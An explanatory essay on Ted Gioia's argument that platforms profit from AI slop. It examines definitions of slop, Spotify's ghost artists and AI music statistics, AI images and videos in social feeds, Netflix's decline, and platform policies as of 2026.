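# Ted Gioia on AI slop and the decline of online culture

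## Gioia's argument and the meaning of slop

Slop is low-quality, mass-produced digital content, usually made with generative AI. The American music historian Ted Gioia argues that large web platforms fill themselves with slop because it earns them more than serious work does. He makes the case in The Honest Broker, his newsletter on music, media and culture, and most broadly in its annual "State of the Culture" address. His argument began with complaints about how phone apps reward their users, and AI entered it fairly late.

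Gioia made his reputation in jazz. According to the biography on his website, *Ted Gioia*, he has written 12 books, including *The History of Jazz* and *The Jazz Standards*, and taught in Stanford's music department in the 1980s. He also has a Stanford MBA and worked as a consultant at McKinsey and the Boston Consulting Group. His business background shows in the newsletter he launched in 2021, where his writing about the decline of culture is often about margins, prices and control of distribution.

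### What counts as slop

In *41 posts tagged “slop”*, the programmer Simon Willison collects examples of slop, which he defines as AI-generated content that is both unrequested and unreviewed. The definition does not depend on quality, so a terrible AI picture that somebody asked for is not slop. Willison's "classic" case dates from May 2025, when the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that attributed nonexistent books to real authors. A vice president of the newspaper's owner admitted that nobody there had reviewed the section. Willison does not always follow his own definition, though. When University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum, he called the result "grade A slop" while noting that the researchers had reviewed the comments first.

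Merriam-Webster's editors, who made slop their word of the year for 2025, restored quality as a criterion. They define slop as digital content of low quality "produced usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence". The word "usually" is ambiguous. If it modifies only "in quantity", slop has to come from AI, but if it modifies the whole phrase, a person can make slop too.

In a July 2024 passage that Willison quotes, Ryan Broderick, who writes the internet-culture newsletter Garbage Day, identifies three features of slop: it feels worthless to the person receiving it, it feels forced on them by a corporation or an algorithm, and it feels optimized to be that way. He treats the last as crucial. Most of his examples are the work of people. He counts Taylor Swift's stream of alternate versions of her songs and the marketing of *Deadpool & Wolverine* as slop, but not *Dune: Part Two*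 or Kendrick Lamar's long promotion of "Not Like Us". The weakness of this definition is that all three features are feelings, so a Swift fan and a Swift sceptic who disagree about a record have no way to settle it.

Later writers use the word differently. A Bluesky user whom Willison quotes defined slop in March 2026 as something that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce, which would include plenty of human writing. The columnist in MediaPost's *A Human-Generated Rant* (2026) thinks most human work now deserves the label. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2026), in *Slop Style*, reserves the word for "anything inferior produced by AI" and expects the insult to fade as the output improves. He points to AI-made music videos about scientific papers, some of which he finds amazing. Broderick has meanwhile shifted focus to AI itself, and in *An AI-generated internet is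 boring actually* (2026) describes an AI-generated internet as one that humans don't have to care about.

Broderick's 2024 definition of slop fits Gioia's argument best. Gioia, who has written his own "Slop Manifesto", mainly objects to what platforms profit from serving, whether or not it was made with AI. A strict AI-only definition would exclude the stock music that Spotify carries under invented performer names.

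### From intermittent rewards to a flattened culture

In a March 2023 essay, Gioia started from the idea of intermittent reinforcement. As Falseto's *Scroll-and-swipe doom* (2023) summarizes it, experimenters found that they could manipulate rats more easily when rewards and punishments came unpredictably. A feed works in a similar way. Most swipes bring little of interest, but an occasional one brings something delightful, and the user keeps swiping because the next one might too. Gioia thought a whole culture was moving to this model. He said that musicians were speeding up their songs and shortening them from three minutes to two, that novelties were going stale sooner, and that everything was getting dumber. His only evidence for the last claim was to invite readers to look around. He was still hopeful, and expected a "decisive majority" to refuse to give up books, music and museums once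 they had experienced them.

"The State of the Culture, 2024" is the best-known version of the idea, and The Honest Broker lists it as the newsletter's most viewed article of that year. Gioia distinguishes between art, entertainment and distraction. The columnist David Brooks (2024), in *The Junkification of American Life*, explains that art makes demands on people, while entertainment gives them what they want. Distraction is Gioia's word for endless scrolling and swiping, which he describes as "just ceaseless activity" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2024). His illustration, as Toby Coffman recounts in *hopping off the dopamine loop*, shows an entertainment fish eating an art fish while a larger distraction fish eats both. In Gioia's account, superhero films had crowded out serious drama, and TikTok and Instagram were now crowding out the films. Hollywood layoffs and a falling number of new scripted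 series are consistent with this account, but also with the simpler explanation that studios ordered too many series during the streaming boom and then stopped.

A year later, in The Honest Broker's *The State of the Culture, 2025* (2025), Gioia turned from what people consume to the companies that arrange it. The web of twenty years ago was flat, he writes, meaning that anybody could reach anybody, but today it is "flattened" into uniformity. Facebook once kept him in touch with old classmates and friends overseas. Now it shows him the same memes and short videos as every other platform, and censored links make it hard to leave. He says companies do this because uniformity is more profitable. He thinks the same motive destroyed craftsmanship, made every mall look alike and turned buildings into boxes, and that corporations now impose uniformity on people, who date, order dinner and talk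 to friends through standardized apps.

Gioia concedes that the companies never intended to make culture boring or teenagers depressed. Yet he rejects the critic Rebecca Nicholson's suggestion that an "invisible hand" is pushing everyone towards the same taste, because 20 or 30 identifiable people run the largest platforms and media companies. (In the 2026 address he puts the number who control the culture at about fifty.) These claims are hard to reconcile, because an invisible hand more or less means a result that nobody planned and that follows from each firm's pursuit of profit. Replacing all thirty executives would change little if uniformity were still profitable. Identifying them shows who could act differently, which matters for regulation, but it is poor evidence that they chose the outcome. Gioia bases his claim of sameness on his own feeds, the look of corporate logos and Nicholson's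 similar impression, without measuring it.

### Attention and investor pressure

In these essays, Gioia gives two explanations for the spread of slop without separating them, and they lead to different predictions. One is that platforms rank content by engagement (views, clicks, comments, time spent) and sell advertising against it, so they serve whatever holds attention. If so, slop spreads because people watch it, and it should decline when they stop. The other is that companies have spent so much of their investors' money on AI that they must push it on customers who never asked for it. In that case, AI features should appear even where hardly anyone wants them.

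Gioia relies on brain chemistry for the attention explanation. *The Rise of Dopamine Culture* (Thompson, 2024) reproduces a passage from his 2024 address in which he writes that addicts eventually pursue the stimulus mainly "to avoid the pain of dopamine deprivation". He compares this with opioid dependence, which makes pain worse beyond a certain level, and says that phones now give everybody the same experience. He cites Dr. Len Lantz on an abnormal pattern of brain activation in people with anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, but this pattern does not show whether phones caused it.

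Gioia also oversimplifies the chemistry. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have argued since the 1990s that dopamine has more to do with wanting a reward than with enjoying it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food, yet they still show the facial reactions of pleasure when sugar touches the tongue. So "dopamine deprivation" is a bad name for missing pleasure. This correction helps Gioia's argument as much as it hurts it, because wanting without enjoying fairly describes somebody who keeps swiping through videos they do not like. His 2023 argument from unpredictable rewards does not depend on dopamine. But his medical claim, that phones leave people in general in something like opioid withdrawal, is unsupported, because it would require studies of phone users and the passage offers none.

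Gioia states the investor explanation most fully in "The Force-Feeding of AI on an Unwilling Public" (2025). Patheos' *Making Us Buy AI That We Don’t Want* quotes it at length. Gioia starts from a survey in which only 8% of the public would pay for AI, and asks whether any innovation that helped society ever had so few willing buyers. Everybody, he says, wanted electricity, radio and refrigerators, and paid for them. He argues that AI companies cannot recover their costs by selling AI this way, so they bundle it into products that people already need, raise the price, hide the losses and then present the captive customers as enthusiasts. The blogger's example is Microsoft's addition of its Copilot assistant to Word, at $3 more a month. According to the extracts in *Am I Chicken Little?* (samchasler, 2025), Gioia wants transparency, opt-in, liability and intellectual-property laws, and failing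 those, voter initiatives or class-action suits. That blogger agrees with most of it but objects that nobody has to stay, because LibreOffice is free and people can leave Facebook.

*Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, by the economist Paul Krugman, lends some support to the investor explanation. Krugman thinks AI companies promised that the technology would rapidly transform the economy partly to impress Wall Street and partly to frighten businesses into adopting it. However, companies could exaggerate in a sales pitch like this even if their product were popular.

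The survey Gioia cites does not support as strong a conclusion as he draws from it, because people may want a feature even if they refuse to pay extra for it. Many people who use web search every day would presumably refuse to pay for that too. YouGov conducted the survey for ZDNET and Aberdeen Research in March 2025, and the question was about paying extra for AI assistant features in products people use, as the title of Jikguard's *Only 8% of Americans would pay extra for AI* (2025) indicates. In the same survey, 71% said they would not pay extra, and 31% said they would stop using a product if they could not turn off its AI, as EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns* reports. The 31% figure is better evidence for Gioia than the 8%, since it bears directly on bundling.

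Use has grown enormously since. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Earlier figures from the company for ChatGPT alone were more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every eighteen users. American surveys also find that few people pay. Verasight's *Eight in ten Americans who recently used AI spent nothing on AI*, a poll of 993 people in summer 2025, found that 83% of recent users had paid nothing in the previous month, and CPTV puts the share of US households that pay for AI for personal use at 3%. Gioia was right that few people pay for AI but wrong to infer that few want it, because hundreds of millions of people choose to use ChatGPT every week when they could ignore it.

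OpenAI's totals do not answer Gioia's complaint about bundling, because they do not show how many people like ChatGPT but resent AI music on Spotify or AI answers above their search results. Usage figures for bundled features are a misleading measure of demand. Brookings cites a Gallup and Telescope study from late 2024 in which about 99% of Americans used a product with AI features weekly, navigation apps included, but only 36% realized that the products used AI. Gioia's claim that dislike is growing has also held up. Quinnipiac (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. In an NBC News poll that Fortune (2026) reported in March, 46% of registered voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively. Gioia's comparison with the refrigerator does not account for people using AI heavily while thinking badly of it.

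### Netflix and audience capture

In July 2026 Netflix released disappointing quarterly results and its shares, already down 45% by Gioia's count in June, fell again. Gioia (2026), in *The Collapse at Netflix Signals the End of Audience Capture*, took this as the beginning of the end for the dominant business strategy in tech. He uses "audience capture" to mean that a company wins customers with low prices, comes to regard them as captive, and then offers less and charges more. This is nearly the reverse of how commentators often use the term, for a writer or broadcaster whose followers pull him towards whatever they applaud. Netflix, he says, cut the number of new scripted series after a peak in 2022 while raising subscription prices. At the Boston Consulting Group he and his colleagues called this a milking strategy, and they knew that it eventually destroys the business. He sees variants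 at Google, Meta, X and Apple, and in the printer and toner business.

Gioia presents AI slop as a way for companies to offer less. They use AI to cut the cost of content and their dependence on human creators, which he names as a key reason for his attacks on slop. In 2023 and 2024 he argued that cheap content succeeded because people could not stop looking at it. Now he argues that companies offer it because they assume people will stay regardless, and that they profit from the saving. In the force-feeding essay he called for legislation, but he now expects customers to leave and companies to go back to serving them. He was similarly optimistic in 2023 and 2025, when he predicted a popular revolt. Netflix is weak evidence for his argument about AI, because Gioia names no Netflix programme that AI replaced, and cutting back on scripted series requires no AI.

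Other analysts explain the decline differently. Evan Shapiro (2026), in *THE NETFLIX ERA IS OFFICIALLY OVER*, blames social video and independent creators, and M.G. Siegler, in *Netflix Needs a New Shakeup*, argues that YouTube has outflanked Netflix. Siegler's article also notes that Netflix shows have historically drawn their biggest audiences in their first season, which weakens one of Gioia's warning signs, that viewers skip second seasons. Media consultant Doug Shapiro, whose views Fortune (2026) reported in January, sees Netflix scrambling to survive a flood of AI-era content. If the viewers went to YouTube and TikTok, Gioia's 2024 account of distraction displacing entertainment explains Netflix's decline better than his 2026 account does, and the captive audience has moved to other platforms that depend on attention.

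Gioia's record of predicting Netflix's performance is mixed. He was already writing in 2022 that the company would falter, but its shares reached all-time highs in the summer of 2025, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Netflix co-CEO Greg Peters About Engagement and Warner Bros*. Events in the months after his July essay fit his forecast better. Netflix laid off around 1,000 people, 6% of its staff, in October 2026 and announced the departure of its chief content officer the next day, according to Oliver Bateman's *Netflix is no longer a cultural behemoth* (2026). Gioia gave the leading audience-capture companies at most 12 to 18 months before the worst damage reached their accounts, a deadline that falls between July 2027 and January 2028.

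## Music streaming, from invented artists to AI tracks

Gioia's quarrel with Spotify began over jazz, two years before the AI song generators Suno and Udio arrived. In April 2022 he searched the service for "jazz", opened the first playlist it offered and recognized two names in the first 15 tracks. One of the artists he didn't recognize was Hara Noda, who had released two tracks with a coffee cup on the cover. Gioia reported in *The Fake Artists Problem Is Much Worse Than You Realize* that one of them had almost four million plays, more than most of the tracks on Jon Batiste's *We Are*, which had just won the Grammy for album of the year. Noda's other track had about four thousand. This thousandfold gap is the best evidence in the essay, because placement on a featured playlist explains it much more easily than a difference in quality between two tracks by the same performer.

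Gioia blamed passive listening. People ask a smart speaker for music to study or cook to and never look at the names, so whoever fills the playlist decides who gets paid. Noda seemed to be a real drummer and producer in Sweden, but Gioia quoted a finding that "about 20 people are behind over 500 artist names". Invented performers like these, under whose names companies release stock or commissioned music, are now usually called ghost artists. Gioia also reported claims from an anonymous insider, which he warned he could not verify. The insider alleged that suppliers paid composers a flat fee, or a small advance and a reduced royalty, and that every streaming service took part. The insider also said that these artists appeared on playlists controlled by Sony, which would make the record labels participants as well as victims.

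Some readers who commented on Gioia's 2022 essay saw nothing new in what he described, since Muzak and easy-listening radio had supplied anonymous background music for decades. One asked why session musicians who record "schlock" for a living should count as fake. The music itself was indeed nothing new, but a streaming service both chooses the tracks on its playlists and pays for them, so it can save money by choosing cheaper ones.

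Gioia's next example came from a listener named Adam Faze, who kept hearing the same 53-second tune on Spotify under titles such as "Trumpet Bublefig" and "Whomping Clover", each with a different artist and composer. Faze collected 49 versions, and another user quickly found ten more. Gioia pointed out in *Spotify Gives 49 Different Names to the Same Song* that splitting a tune this way hides how often people hear it. Faze suspected that Spotify was steering listeners towards music it could license cheaply or buy outright. Gioia quoted the company's denial, "We pay royalties—sound and publishing—for all tracks on Spotify", but the company could pay royalties on everything and still pay less for some tracks. Gioia admitted that there might be another explanation, and he had no evidence of who had uploaded the copies. An outside supplier might have done it to collect royalties under many names.

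### What Liz Pelly found

The journalist Liz Pelly supplied much of the missing evidence in the January 2025 issue of Harper's. According to The FADER's summary of her investigation, *Spotify is populating its playlists with “ghost artists”* (2024), Spotify introduced a programme in 2017 known internally as Perfect Fit Content. Partner companies supplied music for hundreds of artist profiles, many of them otherwise empty, and accepted lower royalties. The tracks went onto large playlists such as Deep Focus, which had more than 4.5 million subscribers, and Cocktail Jazz. Pelly also reported that Spotify sidelined or replaced editors who resisted.

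This confirmed Gioia's main suspicion, that Spotify was filling mood playlists with cheaper music to improve its margins. It did not establish who had uploaded the tune with 49 titles, or whether the anonymous insider was right that every other service did the same. Pelly's article also includes the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter's finding about twenty songwriters and more than 500 "artists", but Gioia was already quoting that finding in 2022, so the two accounts are not independent evidence for it.

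People composed and played much of this music. The music-technology site CDM called it "essentially human-generated slop", with AI versions soon to follow. Chris Dalla Riva, who writes a newsletter about music and data, would probably disagree, because his article *The Slop Problem is Worse Than You Think* separates slop from "filler", which needs human labour, takes up space and can grow only at a limited rate. Ghost artists are hard to classify this way, because musicians made the tracks but the names on them deceive the listener. Spotify had a reason to prefer cheap music, and a system for promoting it, years before AI could produce a passable song.

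### Who profits from a stream

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay rights holders from a royalty pool. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that they divide the pool pro rata, so an artist's share of the payout matches their share of all streams. Spotify pays nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous twelve months.

Suppose a service has a pool of $1,000 for the month and its users play 100,000 tracks. A jazz trio with 1,000 of those plays has 1% of the total and earns $10. The table shows how three events would change that. It assumes that the service licenses stock music at half the normal rate and keeps the difference, and that any new music takes plays from everybody else in proportion to the plays they already have.

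| Event (illustrative figures) | Total plays | Trio's plays | Trio earns | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service puts cheap stock music on its playlists, which gets 10,000 plays | 100,000 | 900 | $9 | Supplier $50, service $50 |
| A fraudster's bots add 25,000 fake plays of AI tracks | 125,000 | 1,000 | $8 | Fraudster $200 |
| Listeners choose AI songs for 10,000 of their plays | 100,000 | 900 | $9 | Uploader $100 |

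The trio loses money in every case, which is why musicians tend to describe all of this as one problem. In February 2026 several artists' rights groups published an open letter, "Say No To Suno", complaining that AI music dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists. The service, however, profits only from the stock music. Its bill stays at $1,000 when bots do the listening and when people freely choose AI songs, because an AI song on ordinary terms costs the service as much per play as a Coltrane record.

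Gioia argues that platforms fill themselves with slop because it pays them better. That explains Perfect Fit Content well, but it is a poor fit for AI tracks uploaded by outsiders, unless the service can license those more cheaply too. AI could make the next batch of stock music cheaper, and Pelly's findings give good reason to think Spotify would be interested. But most of the AI tracks now arriving in huge numbers come from outsiders trying to collect money from the royalty pool.

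### Many uploads, few listeners

*An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Chicago, is the most thorough measurement of AI music on Spotify. The researchers started with a catalogue of Spotify metadata that the shadow library Anna's Archive had released. It listed artists, dates and play counts, and the team took no audio from it. Without duplicates, the catalogue held about 185 million tracks, 53 million of them released since the start of 2024. The researchers looked up these newer tracks on Deezer, a French streaming service that runs its own AI detector and labels the results. They found 40.7 million of them (77%) on Deezer. They also mapped Spotify's recommendation links between 33 million tracks and counted plays from January to May 2026.

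AI tracks grew from under 1% of weekly releases in January 2024 to more than 40% in early November 2025, and now make up 5.1% of the catalogue. Their share of everything else is much smaller:

- They are 1.2% of the tracks in the recommendation network.
- By the team's estimate they earned about 0.3% of royalties in the first five months of 2026, or $13.4 million.
- Over those months 92.7% of them had negligible plays, meaning fewer than 1,000 in total.

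The last figure is less damning given that 67.5% of human-made tracks did no better. Most music on Spotify has almost no audience, whether people or AI made it. The gap is wider at the top, where 1% of human tracks passed 100,000 plays, compared with 0.1% of AI tracks. Listeners also seem less loyal to AI acts. After a first big hit, the median daily plays of later releases were 16 times those of earlier ones for human musicians, but only five times for AI musicians.

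Uploading thousands of AI-generated songs can be profitable even if almost nobody plays them. Wu and colleagues calculated that a $100 annual subscription to a generator yields about 6,000 songs. A distributor, which delivers music to the streaming services, will take them all for $26 a year or less. The whole batch therefore costs at most $126, or about two cents a song. A track with 6,000 plays a month earns roughly $200 a year, so one such track more than covers the cost even if the other 5,999 earn nothing.

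The researchers classed as "slop artists" the 2.7% of AI musicians who release at least 30 tracks a month. By October 2025 they were putting out more music than all other AI musicians combined. One AI artist had uploaded over 60,000 tracks, and the most varied artists covered dozens of genres. In the latest month of data, 254 slop artists produced 1,772 tracks that reached 6,000 plays, while 2,196 other AI musicians produced 6,703. The classification depends only on volume, so it includes prolific hobbyists and excludes people who upload five terrible songs a month.

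Uploaders can also try to make money by faking the audience. Deezer reported in July 2026, and again in October, that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. In *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), Deezer puts their share of streams at 1–3%. It found that up to 85% of AI-track streams in 2025 were fraudulent, against 8% across its whole catalogue, and it excludes fraudulent streams from royalties. If the 85% still holds, genuine listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams on Deezer. These figures also suggest that AI tracks account for at most about a third of streaming fraud on Deezer.

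Deezer's listening figures are weak evidence about taste, because the company keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and says this limits their reach. Spotify had no such blanket rule in early 2026, so the 0.3% that Wu and colleagues estimated is more informative. But their estimate carries over any mistakes in Deezer's labels, and the researchers showed that uploaders could evade the detector. They altered 20 Suno songs with compression, pitch shifts, reverb or audio reconstruction, and all 20 appeared on Deezer without an AI label. (Deezer told them it saw little sign of uploaders trying this.) However, some of the plays they counted on Spotify may have come from bots, which would make the real audience smaller still.

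These numbers are strong evidence against the idea that engagement rewards slop, at least in music. If ranking by engagement favoured AI tracks, they should have a larger share of plays than of the catalogue. But their share of royalties, which follow plays, is only about one-seventeenth of their share of the catalogue. Low production costs and fraud are enough to explain the flood of uploads. Wu and colleagues estimate that 1,632 AI tracks did earn more than $1,000 each between January and May 2026, and uploaders are betting on rare successes like these.

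### Can listeners tell?

In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online in eight countries for Deezer. After hearing two AI songs and one real one, 97% failed to tell the AI music from the human music (Deezer, 2025). This makes it harder to accept Wu and colleagues' view that the low share of AI tracks in recommendations suggests listeners strongly prefer human music.

The test had a large sample but only three songs, and the result is odder than the headlines suggested. If success meant labelling all three songs correctly, random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, far more than the reported 3%. People who heard no difference would not do that badly, so either these particular songs misled them or the scoring was stricter than it appears. The test shows that well-chosen AI songs can fool nearly everybody, but not how often an average upload would.

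Even so, it changes how one should read the play counts. Most AI tracks probably go unheard because nobody comes across them, and only a few reach a listener who could reject them. The same is true of the human-made tracks with negligible plays. Hara Noda's two tracks were already a sign of this in 2022, when the one with millions of plays was on a playlist. If Spotify chose to put AI music on Deep Focus, people might well listen to it for hours without noticing, and low engagement today doesn't rule that out. Many of them would object if they found out, since 73% of streaming users in the same survey wanted to know when a service was recommending fully AI-generated music.

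### Is the war on slop being won?

In August 2025 Spotify did not label AI music and would not say whether it planned to. "Spotify doesn't police the tools artists use in their creative process", a spokesperson told NPR (*AI-generated music is here to stay*, 2025). A month later the company announced new rules and said that content farms were using AI to push "slop" into the system. The rules included a stronger policy against impersonation, a spam filter and a standard way to disclose AI use in song credits (Lee, 2025, *Spotify removes 75m spammy sludge AI tracks*). Universal Music, the largest record company, welcomed the rules as "important steps forward", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*.

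Within days, Gioia (2025) wrote in *Spotify Backs Down* that "we are winning the war against AI slop", both at the grass roots and inside organizations. Most of the essay is for paying subscribers, but the free opening gives an example from Reddit. The moderators of one forum decided to allow AI pictures, and users won by mocking them with slop of their own. The essay's title was generous to Spotify, which had moved against spam and impersonation but still accepted and recommended AI music and left disclosure to the artist.

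A later experiment undercut his claim. In November and December 2025, Wu and colleagues created AI performers and sent 88 AI songs to 11 distributors. Five of the distributors said they did not accept AI music, yet four of those five approved every song they received. Two distributors rejected 15 songs between them, but neither did so because the songs were AI-generated. Spotify accepted the other 73. None of this broke Spotify's rules, but it showed that spammers faced few obstacles.

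Impersonation also continued, although the rules did forbid it. In March 2026, Gioia's *Is Spotify Enabling Massive Impersonation of Famous Jazz Musicians?* described a counterfeit record credited to the pianist Benny Green and the late singer Freddy Cole. It was still streaming a week after Green had appealed for help getting Spotify to act. Spotify had also recommended a new track credited to the dead trumpeter Nat Adderley, with no trumpet on it and a picture of a three-handed bassist. One reader counted nine fakes among the 65 tracks in his Release Radar, the playlist where Spotify suggests new music. He is a single listener with a taste for jazz, so his 14% is weak evidence about other people's feeds. However, TIME's *AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians* (2026) reports that Sony Music had by then asked for the removal of more than 135,000 AI songs that impersonated its artists. Outsiders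 had also begun labelling suspected AI artists, and 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* describes one public database of them. Gioia had announced in September that slop was losing, but by March he was warning that it could spread "like a cancer" through the music economy.

Spotify made a bigger concession in August 2026, when it announced an "AI Persona" badge for profiles whose public identity appears to be AI-generated. It said it would by default leave their music out of its editors' playlists and automatic recommendations. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges* (2026) reports that by October Spotify had badged thousands of profiles and withdrawn more than 50 million slop and spam tracks from recommendations. Spotify also said it had removed over 75 million spam tracks, the same figure it had given thirteen months earlier. It admitted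 that AI detection has limits and will get harder.

Public anger may have helped bring this about, as Gioia would expect. Spotify says listeners had complained about profiles that only seemed human. PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI Persona artists from recommendations in mid-September* (2026) notes that the announcement came within days of the European Union's AI transparency rules taking effect on August 2, so the law may also have contributed. Gioia's claim of victory looks better now than it did in March, if winning means keeping slop away from listeners. But uploads of AI tracks to Deezer have risen from 50,000 a day in November 2025 to nearly 90,000.

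Spotify's badge concerns the performer's identity, not how the music was made. Reviewers look for photorealistic AI-generated identities, starting with profiles that have a sizeable audience. A real person who releases a thousand Suno songs under their own name and photograph doesn't qualify for the badge. Neither does a Swedish session player whose stock jazz appears under an invented name and a picture of a coffee cup.

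## AI pictures and clips in social feeds, and the effect on the arts

The AI pictures that Gioia wrote about in February 2025 are hard to miss, unlike ghost-artist jazz, which works best when nobody notices it. *The New Aesthetics of Slop*, published in The Honest Broker, treats slop as an art movement, the successor to Cubism and Dada, and dates it from about 2023, when generative AI took off. Gioia gives the movement the motto "Make It Whack!", a play on Ezra Pound's instruction to the modernists to make it new. His own contribution is a picture of Vladimir Putin and Taylor Swift on a motorbike, with teddy bears celebrating their coming wedding.

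The essay's mock manifesto calls slop art "flat, awkward, stale, listless, and often ridiculous" and says that even its makers laugh at it. Gioia complains that serious film-makers, novelists and painters can't find money while tech companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars to produce pictures like his. He thinks the audience enjoys the joke partly because they know how much money was wasted on it.

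That sum is misleading because most of it went to general-purpose AI, which also writes software and answers questions. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialized text-to-video services will make about 7 billion clips in 2026, using roughly 72,600 graphics processors. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would cost $2.2 billion, or about 1% of $200 billion. The estimate leaves out still pictures and some kinds of AI video, but even five times as much would be a small part of the total. Gioia has a better case on video alone, since OpenAI closed its Sora app in spring 2026 even though people had posted 3.3 million public clips there in 54 days.

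His last claim is that people have begun to imitate slop, staging real events so that they look AI-generated. He gives three examples:

- A plane landed upside down. This was presumably the regional jet that overturned at Toronto in February 2025, which was an accident.
- A film star slapped the host at the Oscars. Will Smith did this in March 2022, before Gioia's own starting date for the style.
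- A presidential candidate left his private jet in a garbage truck with his name on it. Donald Trump did stage this for the cameras, but Joe Biden had seemed to call his supporters garbage the day before, which explains the truck without any help from AI.

These examples show that Gioia now thinks of AI when he looks at real photographs, but not that anyone is copying slop. One of his readers thought the style was older than AI, and compared it to insurance commercials that are wacky on purpose and never funny.

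### Who profits from crab Jesus?

Many Facebook users have mistaken AI images for real ones, unlike the audience Gioia describes, which knows it is looking at slop. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024), a study by Stanford and Georgetown researchers, examined 120 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images. The Pages had a median of 71,000 followers, and their images had drawn hundreds of millions of engagements and exposures. An AI picture of a kitchen got 40 million views and was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. A picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs and captioned "Made it with my own hands!", got 209,000 engagements. Commenters congratulated nonexistent children on their paintings, although a minority recognized the images as AI-generated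 and warned the others.

Spam Pages made money by putting a link under the picture to a website full of advertisements. Scam Pages offered goods that didn't exist or tried to get personal details from commenters. Some Pages had stolen their audience. A touring band's Page with about 9,400 followers changed its name to "Life Nature" in December 2023, began posting AI pictures, and gained some 300,000 followers in a week, far more than the new posts could explain.

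Facebook showed the pictures to people who had never followed these Pages. Recommended posts from unfollowed sources grew from 8% of Feed views in mid-2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023, and DiResta and Goldstein suspect that the ranking algorithm favoured AI images because people reacted to them. This fits Gioia's explanation about attention much better than anything in the Spotify data does. But the researchers chose Pages because they posted AI images, so the study cannot show how common such images were, and they inferred the algorithm's role partly from their own feeds.

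Producers can also earn directly from the platforms. Li and Banks (2026) note in *Defective, Amplified, Contested* that TikTok's rewards programme is open to creators with 100,000 views in the past 30 days. They describe a 60-second AI melodrama about a jilted ginger cat that has had 186.5 million views. On YouTube, the video-editing company Kapwing found 278 channels among 15,000 trending ones that posted nothing but slop, and Search Engine Journal gives their estimated advertising revenue as $117 million a year. That averages about $420,000 a channel, but the total is only about 0.3% of the roughly $36 billion YouTube took in advertising in 2024.

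YouTube pays eligible creators the same share of advertising revenue whether people or AI made the clip. Showing AI clips therefore doesn't save YouTube money, whereas Spotify saved money by using cheap stock jazz. YouTube gains only if AI clips keep people watching. Meta's Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, is closer to what Gioia describes, because Meta supplies both the feed and the tool for making the videos.

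### How much of the feed is AI?

Kapwing staff opened a new TikTok account in May 2026 for *The TikTok AI Slop Report* and classified 294 of the first 500 videos they were shown (59%) as slop. In an earlier test with a new YouTube account, 104 of the first 500 Shorts (21%) were AI-generated, according to The Decoder. Each figure comes from a single account with no viewing history, so a regular user may see much less. The TikTok count also includes cheaply made compilations with AI scripts and voice-overs, so some of the 294 videos may contain no AI pictures.

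In Kapwing's larger sample of 10,742 videos from the pages of popular tags, slop made up 57.4% of videos in the Kids category and about a third in science, health and history, but under 2% in fitness, music and fashion. Perhaps viewers of fitness and fashion videos care more than toddlers do about seeing a particular person. The New York Times got a similar result for children on YouTube. The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026) reports that after a CoComelon video, more than 40% of the recommended Shorts in one 15-minute session appeared to contain AI visuals.

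AI clips also attract many viewers, while most AI songs on Spotify get few listeners. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* identified 354 automated TikTok accounts with over 43,000 posts and more than 4.5 billion views, an average of about 105,000 views per post. A few hits could account for much of that average, and popular accounts are easier for researchers to find. Still, short-video feeds play the next clip automatically, so people can end up watching slop they didn't choose.

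Two rival companies, Pangram and GPTZero, give similar estimates of how much text on LinkedIn is AI-generated. Pangram's browser extension scans the posts its users see, and 404 Media reports that it judged 41% of longer LinkedIn posts fully AI-generated, along with a third on X and one in ten on Reddit and Substack. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero's tool flagged 42% of LinkedIn posts and over 18% of 43 million posts across social media. Both companies sell AI detection, and people who install a detector are probably more suspicious than most.

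None of these figures shows whether platforms favour slop or simply pass on what people upload. Kapwing itself notes that only Google can tell which is happening on YouTube. One could find out by comparing AI's share of uploads with its share of views, as the University of Chicago researchers did with plays on Spotify, but outsiders have no such comparison for video. Coignion and colleagues estimate the supply at 6.2 to 9.5 billion AI videos in 2026, but many never reach a public feed.

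### The rules of July 2026

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 27 social platforms, found that most relied on labels and their existing content rules. Four companies went beyond these measures in July 2026.

Snap was the strictest. It stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos on Spotlight, its short-video feed, although Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* exempts clips that people have edited with Snapchat's own AI tools. On July 16, YouTube made it harder to earn money from repetitive AI videos, emotionally manipulative content and AI avatars discussing sensitive subjects, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). YouTube called this a clarification of its existing policy and still welcomes AI videos. Its parent company has also built a video generator, Veo 3, into Shorts.

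LinkedIn users can now report a post with the option "Seems like AI slop", and Fortune (2026) reports that the tool will also notify authors when they sound inauthentic. On Substack, which hosts Gioia's newsletter, readers can now scan any new post longer than 100 words for AI text, and writers can add a statement about how they work.

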